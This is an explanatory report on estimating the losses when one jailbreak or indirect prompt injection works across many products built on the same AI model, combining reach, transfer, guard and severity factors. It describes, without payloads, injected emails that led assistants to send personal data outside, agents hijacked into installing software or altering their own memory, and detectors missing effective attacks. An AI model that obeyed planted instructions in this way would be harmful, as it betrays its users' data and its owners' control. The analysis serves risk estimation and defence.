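# Estimating the damage when one exploit compromises every deployment of a shared AI model

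## What a fleet-wide exploit is and how to write down its damage

A fleet-wide exploit is an input or technique that makes an AI model break its developer's or deployer's rules, and that an attacker can reuse against many products running on the same model. Such exploits are possible because most companies that build AI products rent a model from one of a small group of developers and add their own software, rather than training a model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this reliance as a source of single points of failure, since one vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. Estimating the damage means working out which products the exploit would work against and how much loss would result from each.

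### The model, the deployment and the fleet

For example, a software firm might sell an email assistant to estate agents. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what should come next. The firm writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before anything from the user, such as to summarise each message, keep a formal tone and never discuss one client with another. The model has no access to a mailbox by itself, so the firm grants tool permissions that let the assistant search the mailbox, draft replies and perhaps send them. The firm may also add guard layers, which are filters, classifiers, monitors or approval steps outside the model's own training that can stop an attack. A filter might scan incoming mail for planted instructions, and an approval step might require the user to confirm before anything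 leaves the company.

That whole package is one deployment. Another firm sells an assistant to dentists and a third sells one to schools, with different prompts and permissions, but all three firms rent the same model. Their deployments belong to that model's fleet, which is every deployment that runs on the model or a close derivative of it. The dentists and the estate agents have no dealings with each other and may not know that their software uses the same model.

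Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and every deployment inherits that training along with its gaps. Guard layers differ from firm to firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some harms may call for several safeguards at once, such as a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and monitors, because no single safeguard is reliable in every context. In the arithmetic below, the training counts as part of the model, and the filters and monitors count as guards.

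### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

People confuse the two main kinds of exploit often enough that Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, wrote a post saying they are different.

In a jailbreak, someone with an ordinary account words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. Davies (2025) describes his team's testing at the UK AI Security Institute in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. He focuses on universal jailbreaks, which keep working through the many exchanges a harmful project needs, rather than on tricks that produce one rude answer.

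In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model will read for an innocent user. Greshake and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Not what you've signed up for*, where a mock search assistant picked up an instruction hidden from ordinary visitors to a Wikipedia page. To attack the email assistant, a stranger only has to send a message and wait for the estate agent to ask for the morning's summary. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no contact with the assistant when it acts.

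In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how language models work. The model receives the firm's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and it has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. He doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely. An attack can do more damage when the model can act as well as write. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which covers agents that browse the web for their users, lists suppressed or false information, actions nobody requested and exposure of private material among the possible results.

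Some authors also use the term "direct prompt injection" for attacks where the user types the malicious instruction. It belongs with jailbreaks when counting damage, because the attacker needs access as a user.

### Outages and faulty updates

Other events also affect many deployments of one model at once. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call it "monoculture collapse" when agents on the same or similar models all fail on the same input, whether that input is accidental or hostile. An estimate of exploit damage has to treat the accidental failures separately, because their damage is calculated differently.

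In a provider outage, the developer's servers stop responding. Every deployment without a substitute loses service, regardless of its system prompt or guard layers, and the owners notice within minutes. Each owner's loss is roughly the length of the outage in hours times their hourly cost of downtime.

A faulty update has no attacker either. Somebody changes the model or its instructions, and behaviour gets worse in every deployment that receives the change. Reid and colleagues mention xAI's chatbot Grok, whose system prompt permitted politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok appeared to treat this as an order to be politically incorrect. Reversing such a change usually fixes the problem.

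The attacker behind an exploit picks targets and adapts when something fails. The service keeps running, unlike in an outage, and the victims may notice nothing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. Records of past outages can therefore help show how many businesses depend on one provider, but they contain no information about how often an attack would work or what it would take from each victim.

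### The loss formula

For a given exploit, the expected loss across the fleet is a sum over deployments:

Loss given the exploit = Σ (r × t × g × s)

For a single deployment the first three factors are probabilities. Averaged over the fleet they become shares.

- r, the reached fraction, is the share of deployments into which the attacker can get the malicious input.
- t, the transfer rate, is the share of reached deployments on which the exploit works when no guard layer intervenes.
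- g, the guard pass rate, is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the guard layers fail to stop.
- s, the severity, is the loss from one compromised deployment.

The sum is the average damage "given the exploit", so the chance that somebody finds such an exploit is a separate estimate. How far the losses bunch together in a bad year depends on correlation between deployments, which the formula leaves out.

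Each factor has to be conditional on the ones before it, so the guard pass rate covers only attacks that reached the model and would have worked. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports counts that show what happens when the factors are not conditional. Participants in the challenge sent malicious emails to a simulated assistant. To succeed, an email had to turn up in the assistant's search, get past the detectors and trigger an outgoing message with the right recipient and content. The two models, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, are long out of date, but the data are unusually complete because the organisers also recorded what the detected emails would have done. The paper counts emails, whereas a fleet estimate would count deployments.

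| Stage in the main phase | Count | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emails submitted | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 | r = 98% |
| Would have worked without detectors | 24,400 | t = 6.7% |
| Worked and escaped the detectors | 3,000 | g = 12% |

The three rates multiply to 0.8%, the share of submissions that succeeded from end to end. Overall, the detectors let through 180,000 of the retrieved emails, or about half. An analyst who used that 50% as the guard pass rate, instead of 12%, would get an estimate of 3.3%, four times too high. The detectors caught effective attacks far more often than weak ones, which Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the goal.

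The error can run the other way. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters on incoming text do not usually catch fully developed attacks, which resemble a con artist's patter more than a computer command. A pass rate averaged over crude attempts would then be too low for these attacks. Double counting is another risk, because many published success rates come from systems with their guards switched on and so already include g. Anyone who mistook the 0.8% above for a transfer rate and multiplied it by 12% again would get 0.1%.

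Severity needs the same care, because the deployments with the most to lose may also be the best protected. In a fleet of 1,000, suppose 900 deployments each stand to lose $1,000 and have a 10% chance of compromise, while the other 100 each stand to lose $1 million and have a 1% chance. Adding up the expected loss of each deployment gives $1.09 million, but multiplying the fleet's average chance by its average severity and by 1,000 gives about $9.2 million. If the two chances were swapped, making the valuable deployments the more exposed ones, the correct expected loss would be about $10 million, but the averages would give about $1.9 million. An analyst with no data on individual deployments can still group them by how much they could lose and apply the formula within each group.

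### When losses add up and when one success is enough

Whether it makes sense to add at all depends on what the attacker wants.

An attacker who wants detailed help towards a biological weapon needs only one deployment to answer. Others would give him much the same text and make the weapon no deadlier, so summing the harm over the fleet would count the same crime once for every deployment he could have asked. The expected damage is the harm of that one crime times the probability that at least one deployment answers. If each of n deployments answered independently with probability p, that probability would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to repeated tries against a single model, where a 1% chance per try becomes about 98% after 392 tries. Deployments that share a model tend to answer or refuse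 together, so the probability rises more slowly across a fleet. Because it can never exceed 100%, the expected damage levels off as the fleet grows.

The fleet's average protection also matters little to an attacker who wants forbidden help, because he can use the weakest deployment where he can open an account. Davies reports that his team has broken every model it tried, but that the effort varied widely. On one model, requests about biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, while other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Across different providers' latest models, the time ranged from roughly half an hour to five hours. A larger fleet gives the attacker more deployments to try and a replacement when an owner cuts him off, but the number of people who go on to misuse the jailbreak probably matters much more than the number of deployments.

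When an exploit turns deployments against their own users, by contrast, the total damage is the sum of the losses at each deployment. OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. The email posed as routine office correspondence and led the assistant to look up an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to an outside site. In testing, it worked half the time with one particular user request. Each mailbox holds different people's data, so two thousand victims are about twice as bad as one thousand. Guard layers reduce the total deployment by deployment. OpenAI says that ChatGPT now checks for transmissions of this kind and either asks the user to confirm or blocks them.

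Damage adds up across deployments if the second compromised deployment causes a loss that the first had not already caused. This test is safer than going by the type of attack. Jailbreaks usually need only one success to do their full damage, and damage from injections usually adds up, but there are exceptions. A customer who talks a shop's support agent into an undeserved refund is attacking as a user, yet his refunds add up from shop to shop, up to each shop's refund limit. An injection aimed at a confidential document that a hundred deployments all hold does all its damage the first time it succeeds.

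### Attack success rate, reached fraction, compromised fraction and money lost

Most published numbers are attack success rates, the share of attempts that a judge marks as successful. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. These rates count every failed attempt, including those by beginners, whereas a real attacker would discard the failures and reuse the attack that worked. A rate of 0.5% therefore does not imply that an exploit would compromise one deployment in 200. The transfer rate is how often a successful attack also works on other deployments, and measuring it requires a separate experiment.

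The rate also depends on how the testers count successes. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 responses per request and the second on a single response. They also show that errors by the judge can make two systems with the same true rate of 50% appear to have rates of 60% and 46%.

The reached fraction depends on access, and a laboratory test usually fixes it in advance. The competition's organisers placed the hostile text where the model was certain to read it, and showed participants the preceding conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and make no claim about how often attacks occur in the world. In a real fleet, a stranger may have no way to reach an assistant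 that reads only mail from colleagues.

Multiplying r, t and g gives the compromised fraction. An exploit that works on half of the deployments it reaches compromises only 1% of the fleet if it reaches a tenth of all deployments and guards stop four attacks in five.

The damage from that 1% may be almost nothing or a great deal. For a system that can call tools, David C puts the impact at the worst that could happen if the attacker controlled those tools directly, which sets a ceiling on s. The ceiling is higher for an assistant that can pay invoices than for one that can only draft replies. Actual losses will often fall below the ceiling, but it is hard to learn how far below from research on attacks. Reid and colleagues leave impact out of their analysis because it depends so heavily on each organisation's circumstances.

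## How many deployments share one model

The loss formula is a sum over deployments, so an estimate needs a count of them. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, points out that little public information exists even on how many people use a given model. An analyst has to decide which deployments run on the same model, then piece together a count from customer figures, surveys and internet scans, which all measure different things.

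### What counts as the same model

A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. All deployments that call one version of a model through its developer's interface run on identical weights, even if their owners buy access in different places. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic offers its Claude models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three firms with three cloud contracts can be running the same model. An exploit is most likely to carry over between such deployments because their training is identical, though a different system prompt or set of tools may still stop it from working.

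Developers often keep older versions available, and a firm can pin its product to one of them so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. An exploit for the newest version may work on older ones if the developer trained them in much the same way. If the developer trains the weakness away in a new version, the fix protects only the deployments that move to it. Counting deployments by product name doesn't show which version each one uses. Röttger and colleagues note that people who use ChatGPT often don't know which model they are talking to, let alone which version.

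Derivatives are harder to classify. In fine-tuning, a firm trains an existing model further on its own examples. Most of the original behaviour usually survives, which makes the exploit more likely to work, and the extra training may also weaken the model's refusals. But fine-tuning can change how the model responds to particular wording, so an exploit that depends on that wording may fail. In distillation, a developer trains a new and usually smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The new model has its own weights and may split text into different units, so it may be susceptible to the same persuasive story as the larger model but react differently to an odd string of characters.

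Many people who run models on their own machines use quantised copies, which store each weight with less precision to save memory. Most exploits for the original probably work on these too. A quantised copy could also have a flaw that the original lacks, which would affect everyone who uses the same compressed format.

Some vendors embed a model in their products without disclosing it. A dental practice may buy booking software whose vendor rents a model, and the vendor may switch models without telling the practice. An exploit works whether or not the model is disclosed, but undisclosed deployments can be left out of the count, and a practice that doesn't know which model its software uses can't act on a warning about that model.

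An analyst can count derivatives in the fleet but give them a lower transfer rate, using the test results in a later section. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that the exploit never works on them.

### Customer figures and business surveys

Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, contains some of the most detailed customer figures from any developer. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million.

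The number of deployments could be far higher. The figure leaves out every customer below $100,000, and a single large customer may run a coding agent, a support assistant and an internal search tool. Some customers are software vendors that sell one product to thousands of firms. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, counted at least 50 AI products with more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, including the developers' own model interfaces. A customer total also doesn't show how many customers use each version of Claude.

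Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reports a survey of 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large enterprises. In mid-2025, it put Anthropic at 32% of business use, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20%, Meta's Llama models at 9% and DeepSeek at 1%. These are shares of use in working products, not of spending. According to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, the figures cover larger US companies and financially successful AI start-ups, and exclude consumer products. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

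Another venture firm, a16z, reached a different ranking. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56% of spending on models and reports that 44% of the companies surveyed used Anthropic in production. The survey covered 100 chief information officers from the Forbes list of the 2,000 largest public companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. a16z also cites a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. These shares add up to about 140% because many companies use both. They measure how many companies might have at least one deployment on each developer's models, not how many deployments each company has.

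All of these surveys date from 2025. Anthropic's number of large customers grew more than twelvefold in the following year, so an analyst in late 2026 should treat the shares as outdated.

### The scan of exposed Ollama servers

Developers can't count deployments of open-weight models because anyone can download and run them. Researchers can find some deployments by scanning the internet. The largest such count comes from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps machines connected to the internet. The Hacker News (2026) covered their results in January.

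SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of scanning for Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. The scans produced 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries.

Of these hosts, 36% appeared in the data exactly once. About 13%, or roughly 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. For estimating the damage from an exploit used next month, the 23,000 are a better starting point than the total number of hosts.

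Although the owners are scattered, they tend to run the same few model families. Llama ranked first, Alibaba's Qwen2 second and Google's Gemma2 third, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days online. One quantised (compressed) format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of hosts. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how quantised models process certain text could therefore expose many of these hosts at once. This warning is based on how common the same models and format are, as the researchers did not test an exploit across the hosts. Q4_K_M can also store many different models, so the 48% do not all run the same weights.

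Just over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to request actions from other software. The models on those hosts support tools, but this figure doesn't show whether the owners have connected any or what those tools could do.

The scan leaves out all Ollama servers behind firewalls, private servers running different software and deployments on commercial interfaces. It may also count one machine several times, because home internet connections can change address. The number of hosts is also not the number of deployments, because a single host can serve several products or none. The most common set-up was two or three models on one host.

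Such counts depend heavily on method. Censys' earlier study, *Ollama Drama*, identified 10,600 exposed instances with high confidence. Only 1,500 of them answered at least one of two simple test questions. More than a quarter were not on Ollama's usual network port, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them. The total of 175,108 accumulated over 293 days and includes machines that were never online together, so the sixteenfold difference between the two counts is not a reliable measure of growth.

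### CyberCube's data problem

Insurers face the same difficulty when they try to work out which of their clients depend on one model. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026) is a paper from CyberCube, a company that sells cyber risk models to insurers. It explains that an "outside-in" scan, which gathers what is visible from outside a company's network, can show that the company uses Claude but can't easily show what it uses Claude for.

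The scan also doesn't show how widely the company has deployed the model, which connectors it permits (the links that give a model access to mailboxes, files or payment systems), or whether an outside contractor set up the workflows. The contractor matters to a fleet estimate because it may have set up all its clients' deployments with the same configuration as well as the same model.

An insurer can put such questions in an underwriting questionnaire, but Laux and colleagues expect even well-meant answers to be wrong or incomplete, since companies change their use of AI so quickly. They favour frequent observation from inside the company, with its consent. CyberCube sells risk data and has an interest in saying that insurers need more of it, but the loss formula does show the gap. Knowing that a company uses Claude lets an insurer add one to the count and infer almost nothing about r, g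 or s for that company.

### The effective number of models

A market with ten models can still be close to a monoculture if one of them has nearly all the deployments. The effective number of independent models summarises this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares:

Effective number = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of deployments that run on model i. For shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. They sum to 0.30, and one divided by 0.30 is about 3.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 models of equal size. The sum is also the chance, here 30%, that two deployments picked at random from a large market run on the same model.

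The result depends on what the analyst treats as one model.

| Assumption about the exploit | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within one of the four models | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3.3 |
| Works on only one of two equal versions of the largest model | 20, 20, 30, 20, 10 | 4.5 |
| Works on both of the two largest models | 70, 20, 10 | 1.9 |

The word "independent" is therefore an assumption about transfer, and market shares alone can't confirm it.

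The effective number can also hide the worst case. A market with one model at 50% and five at 10% each has an effective number of 3.3, the same as the market in the example, but an exploit against its largest model threatens half of all deployments instead of 40%. An estimate of extreme losses should therefore report the largest share as well as the effective number.

Menlo's mid-2025 shares of use give an effective number between 4.3 and 4.7, depending on how the unlisted 13% divides. EMARKETER reports that the chief information officers in a16z's survey expected 53% of 2026 spending to go to OpenAI and 18% each to Anthropic and Google. Those shares give an effective number of 2.8 or 2.9. Both calculations treat each developer as a single model, although each developer sells several.

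### Shares by spending, requests and deployments

Differences between the two samples explain part of that gap, but shares of spending and use would differ even in a single survey. Suppose ten banks each pay $1 million a year for model A, and a thousand shops each pay $1,000 for model B. Model A then has 91% of the spending but only 1% of the deployments.

Real revenue is similarly lopsided. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). By contrast, someone who runs Llama on a home computer pays no fee for the model, so most hosts in the Ollama scan would barely show up in a survey of spending.

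Models' shares of requests differ from their shares of deployments and revenue. A coding agent may call its model hundreds of times to finish one task, while an email assistant might call its model once each morning. Prices per request also vary between models, so a cheap model can handle most requests but earn little of the revenue.

A model's share of deployments is the right measure if an exploit takes about the same amount from each deployment. Its share of requests fits better if each corrupted answer does separate harm. Spending is the easiest figure to find, and it may loosely track how much work a company entrusts to a model. But it is a poor guide to what an attacker could take, because an assistant that approves a few large payments a day costs very little to run.

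### The EU threshold of 10,000 business users

European law has its own measure of how widely a model has spread. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page explains that a model can qualify through its capabilities, which the law presumes to be high if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model that has an equivalent impact, based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

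One of those criteria is the model's reach. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, presumes a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The next criterion is the number of registered end-users. Passing 10,000 business users doesn't automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class. This legal measure of reach is also different from the reached fraction, since an attacker may be unable to get malicious input to most of those businesses.

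The threshold is a reasonable sign that a model has many deployments, but a weak proxy for damage. A model can be "made available" to a business that never builds anything with it. A business that does build something counts once, whether it runs one deployment or serves a million customers. The threshold also ignores how the model is used, so it covers a model that 10,000 firms use to draft marketing copy but not one that 500 firms allow to move money. People who download open weights and run them privately may never register with anyone, so the count may miss them.

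Röttger and colleagues studied how to measure reach because they were concerned about biased answers that gradually shift the views of millions of people. Counting the people who interact with a model directly makes sense for that purpose. They exclude deployment in critical settings such as healthcare and finance, as well as people who only receive a model's automated decisions, for instance from a spam filter. The second exclusion matters for exploit damage, because a spam filter built on a language model processes every email a stranger sends, even if nobody interacts with the model directly.

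Their proposal would nevertheless improve the count. Every company that offers access to models, whether or not it developed them, would report each month how many users made more than a set number of requests to each model. Only companies with few users would be exempt, so a small company that serves many people would still have to report. The reports would cover both chat interfaces and APIs, because one API customer may be a product with many users of its own. An analyst could then estimate the number of users per model version instead of per developer, though the reports would not describe the tools and data behind each deployment.

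## Tool permissions: which deployments can be reached and what each can lose

Owners give their deployments different tools, such as a web search, a mailbox or a payment system, so the same exploit can cost one owner nothing and another millions. Permission to read outside content (web pages, incoming email, shared files) determines whether an attacker's input can reach a deployment, so it largely determines r, the fraction of deployments reached. Permission to read private data, send messages, run code or move money determines the severity s.

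A single tool often affects both whether an attacker can reach a deployment and how much that deployment can lose. For example, a firm that connects its assistant to a mailbox lets strangers send text to the assistant and puts private correspondence at risk.

Most of the evidence on permissions concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to any agent that connects to it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts these tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent. Broadly, perception tools expose an agent to attack and put data at risk, and action tools determine what else an attacker could do.

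### The lethal trifecta as a sorting rule

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker places an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by sending the private data out. This attack fails if the agent lacks any of the three capabilities.

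An analyst can use this as a quick way to sort a fleet. Here it is for four typical deployments.

| Deployment | Untrusted content | Private data | Outward channel | Likely loss from an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chatbot with no tools | No | Only the conversation | No | Close to none |
| Document summariser | Yes, in shared files | The documents it reads | No, if it shows no links or remote images | A false or slanted summary |
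| Mail assistant | Yes, from anyone who can send email | The mailbox | Yes | Stolen correspondence, password resets |
| Coding agent | Yes, in web pages and public bug reports | Private code and credentials | Yes | Stolen code and credentials, malicious commands |

The summariser's place in the table depends on whether it displays remote images. Willison points out that loading an image, or offering the user a link to click, can send stolen information to an attacker. A summariser that displays remote images therefore belongs with the mail assistant, even though its owner never gave it permission to send anything.

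For the coding agent, Willison cites a flaw in the MCP server of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The server could read bug reports that anyone can file, open private code stores and propose public code changes that exposed what it found there. Coding agents can also do harm besides theft. *ASTELD* (2026) applies a broader version of the rule, which also counts the ability to act on outside services, to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its owner's device. OpenClaw's tools have full system privileges, and no sandbox (an isolated environment) separates them from the model. An injected instruction could make the agent install software or alter its own memory files so that the malicious behaviour survives a restart.

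The original rule covers only data theft, so it misses some deployments where an exploit could cause large losses. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them may have no private data worth stealing, but a forged invoice could still empty the account. The rule also ignores jailbreaks, which can make a closed chatbot with no tools give a user forbidden help. And it treats a mailbox with ten messages the same as one with ten years of them. To estimate damage, an analyst also has to ask what the agent can change, and how much it can read or change.

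Few tools have all three capabilities on their own. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. A language model flagged 5,666 of them as potentially risky from their descriptions, after checks by three human reviewers. The researchers then ran the flagged tools in a real agent and confirmed a risky capability in 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools surveyed. Of these, 487 could take in outside text, 406 could read private data, 190 could send data out, and only two could do all three.

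A user who installs a search tool, a file reader and a mail sender from three different publishers has assembled the whole trifecta of untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out, and none of the publishers would know. We therefore can't treat the share of dangerous tools as the share of dangerous deployments, which depends on which tools people install together.

### Expected harm from a single agent

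Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put a quantity on what a single agent can lose. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Their formula is:

Expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × the agent's reach

The formula is adapted from the one banks use to calculate expected loan losses, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the debt the bank fails to recover, and the amount outstanding at default.

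| Bank loan | Agent | How Nagaraj and Lee define the agent's factor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Probability of harmful action | 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the chance of harm at each step and T is the number of steps |
| Loss given default | Severity given harm | Magnitude × (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance that someone detects the action in time and then repairs the damage |
| Exposure at default | The agent's reach | The records, accounts, systems or dollars within the action's scope |

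In the first row, risk depends on how long an agent works unsupervised. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an agent takes 12 steps per session and has a 0.4% chance of a financially harmful action at each step under normal conditions, so the chance of at least one such action is 4.7% per session. With 24 steps, their formula gives 9.2%, slightly less than double, although they describe the growth as faster than proportional. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of practitioners typically allowed an agent no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

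The recovery rate ψ is the share of a loss that the owner can expect to recover, like the share of a defaulted loan that a lender gets back. Suppose an agent wrongly changes $100,000 worth of orders. If the owner has a 90% chance of noticing in time and an 80% chance of then reversing the changes, ψ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the expected loss is $28,000. If the agent instead makes an irrevocable payment, ψ is zero and the owner loses the full amount.

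For one deployment facing one exploit, r × t × g replaces the probability of harmful action, and the other two factors together give s. The two probabilities aren't interchangeable, though, because Nagaraj and Lee count any harmful action, including an agent's own mistakes, while the loss formula starts from an exploit that already exists.

The comparison with banking has limits that affect the estimate. Banks have long records of defaults, but harmful agent actions are rare and attackers change their methods in response to defences, so past frequencies are a weak guide. Somebody can question a bank model's estimate before the bank lends, but an agent's output is itself an action. An attack may also worsen all three factors at once, as discussed in a later section.

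Losses are also hard to add up because they come in different units. Nagaraj and Lee treat financial loss, exposed data and compliance breaches as separate kinds of harm, and argue that there is no defensible way to convert one into another. A dollar total for the whole fleet has to convert them anyway, but an analyst can at least publish the conversion rates and report the number of exposed records alongside the total.

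### Dormant permissions and the capability conversion factor

Banks count part of a borrower's unused credit as exposure, because they assume that someone heading for default will draw on some of it. If a customer owes $2,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, a bank using a credit conversion factor of 50% adds half of the remaining $8,000 and puts the exposure at $6,000.

Nagaraj and Lee propose a "capability conversion factor" for agents. Permissions that an agent never uses in its normal work can become usable under attack, so everyday use understates what an attacker can reach. A support assistant might open 200 customer records a day but have permission to open 100,000. Under the bank's calculation, a factor of 60% gives an exposure of 200 + 0.6 × 99,800, or about 60,000 records, which is about 300 times the daily figure.

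Nobody has measured this factor for real agents, and Nagaraj and Lee give no value for it. David C suggests a ceiling equal to the worst an attacker could do by controlling the tools directly, which amounts to a factor of 100%. Actual attacks may fall short of this because the agent runs out of steps, hits a rate limit or misunderstands the instruction.

Dormant permissions seem to be common. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of email summarisers that can also delete and send mail. Servers also tend to accumulate permissions, because new features request more access and nobody withdraws it when a feature is retired. Anyone who manipulates an agent with several tools gains the combined permissions of those tools.

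Permissions can also be wider than a tool's label suggests. An MCP server running on the user's own computer normally has the same access to files as the user. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and examined 4,806 more closely. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could apparently access files although their registry category didn't mention it. Many have innocent reasons for this access, such as saving notes between sessions, so the paper treats the mismatch only as a coarse warning sign. Tests in isolated environments confirmed 150 vulnerable cases, including Git tools (for managing versions of code) that could expose the user's credentials through ordinary output.

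*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025), a study of 2,562 MCP plugins, found that an installed plugin inherits the power to read and write files, start programs and use the network without restriction. MCP has no central permission system like the one on a phone that asks before an app uses the camera. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that each MCP server sets its own rules. Some check nothing, and many ask for authorisation once and store it, so a permission the user granted for one task can remain available for the next.

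### Surveys and audits of what agents may do

Stein's survey of agent tools is the largest, covering 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and 14 human experts who checked samples agreed with those labels 81% of the time.

Action tools made up 36% of the tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. Much of that growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools raise both r and s, because an agent that can navigate any website will read what strangers have written there and can use any account that is logged in.

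Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the servers. They count installations rather than uses and leave out private tools. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what companies run in production. The totals show which tools exist, but neither they nor the 48% figure for Ollama hosts that advertised tool calling shows what any one deployment has connected.

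*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. It relies on public material and correspondence with developers, and includes no original tests. All five browser agents could click, type and navigate on web pages. Eight of the 13 business workflow platforms could update customer records. Four agents could edit files and run terminal commands.

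Approval rules varied with the type of product. Three developer agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. On six business platforms, a new email or a database change could start a deployed agent with no person involved. This affects r because a stranger who can send the email can also start the agent.

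Staufer and colleagues found documented limits on tool permissions for 8 of the 30 agents and documented sandboxing for 9. Another 9 had no documented guardrails. Some controls may exist without being documented, so the agents may be better protected than these figures indicate. The index also records the most capable version of each product that a customer could readily set up, and many customers will have set up a less capable one.

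Security audits of MCP servers cover a somewhat different risk. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found at least one security problem on 2,183 servers, or 15.2% of those it scanned. It found high-severity problems on 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms. The most common problem was network access without authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers live on the internet and found that 91.8% of those it audited did not use OAuth, a standard way to check who is making a request. It also found 687 tools that let a caller run system commands with no access control.

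An attacker can call an open server like that directly, without fooling any model. The resulting losses would occur even if every model were immune to injection, so they don't count as damage from a fleet-wide exploit. The audits are still useful as evidence about severity, because they show how often powerful tools have weak controls. Their counts go out of date quickly. In *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between measurements about three days apart.

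### Why a few deployments can dominate the total

Severity is the product of how many records or accounts an agent can touch, how much each is worth and what share of the loss nobody can recover. When each of these factors varies widely between deployments, losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with many small losses and a few enormous ones spread over several orders of magnitude. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the method banks use for rare operational losses suits agents better than the one they use for loans. The operational-loss method combines an estimate of how often incidents happen with a heavy-tailed distribution for the size of each loss.

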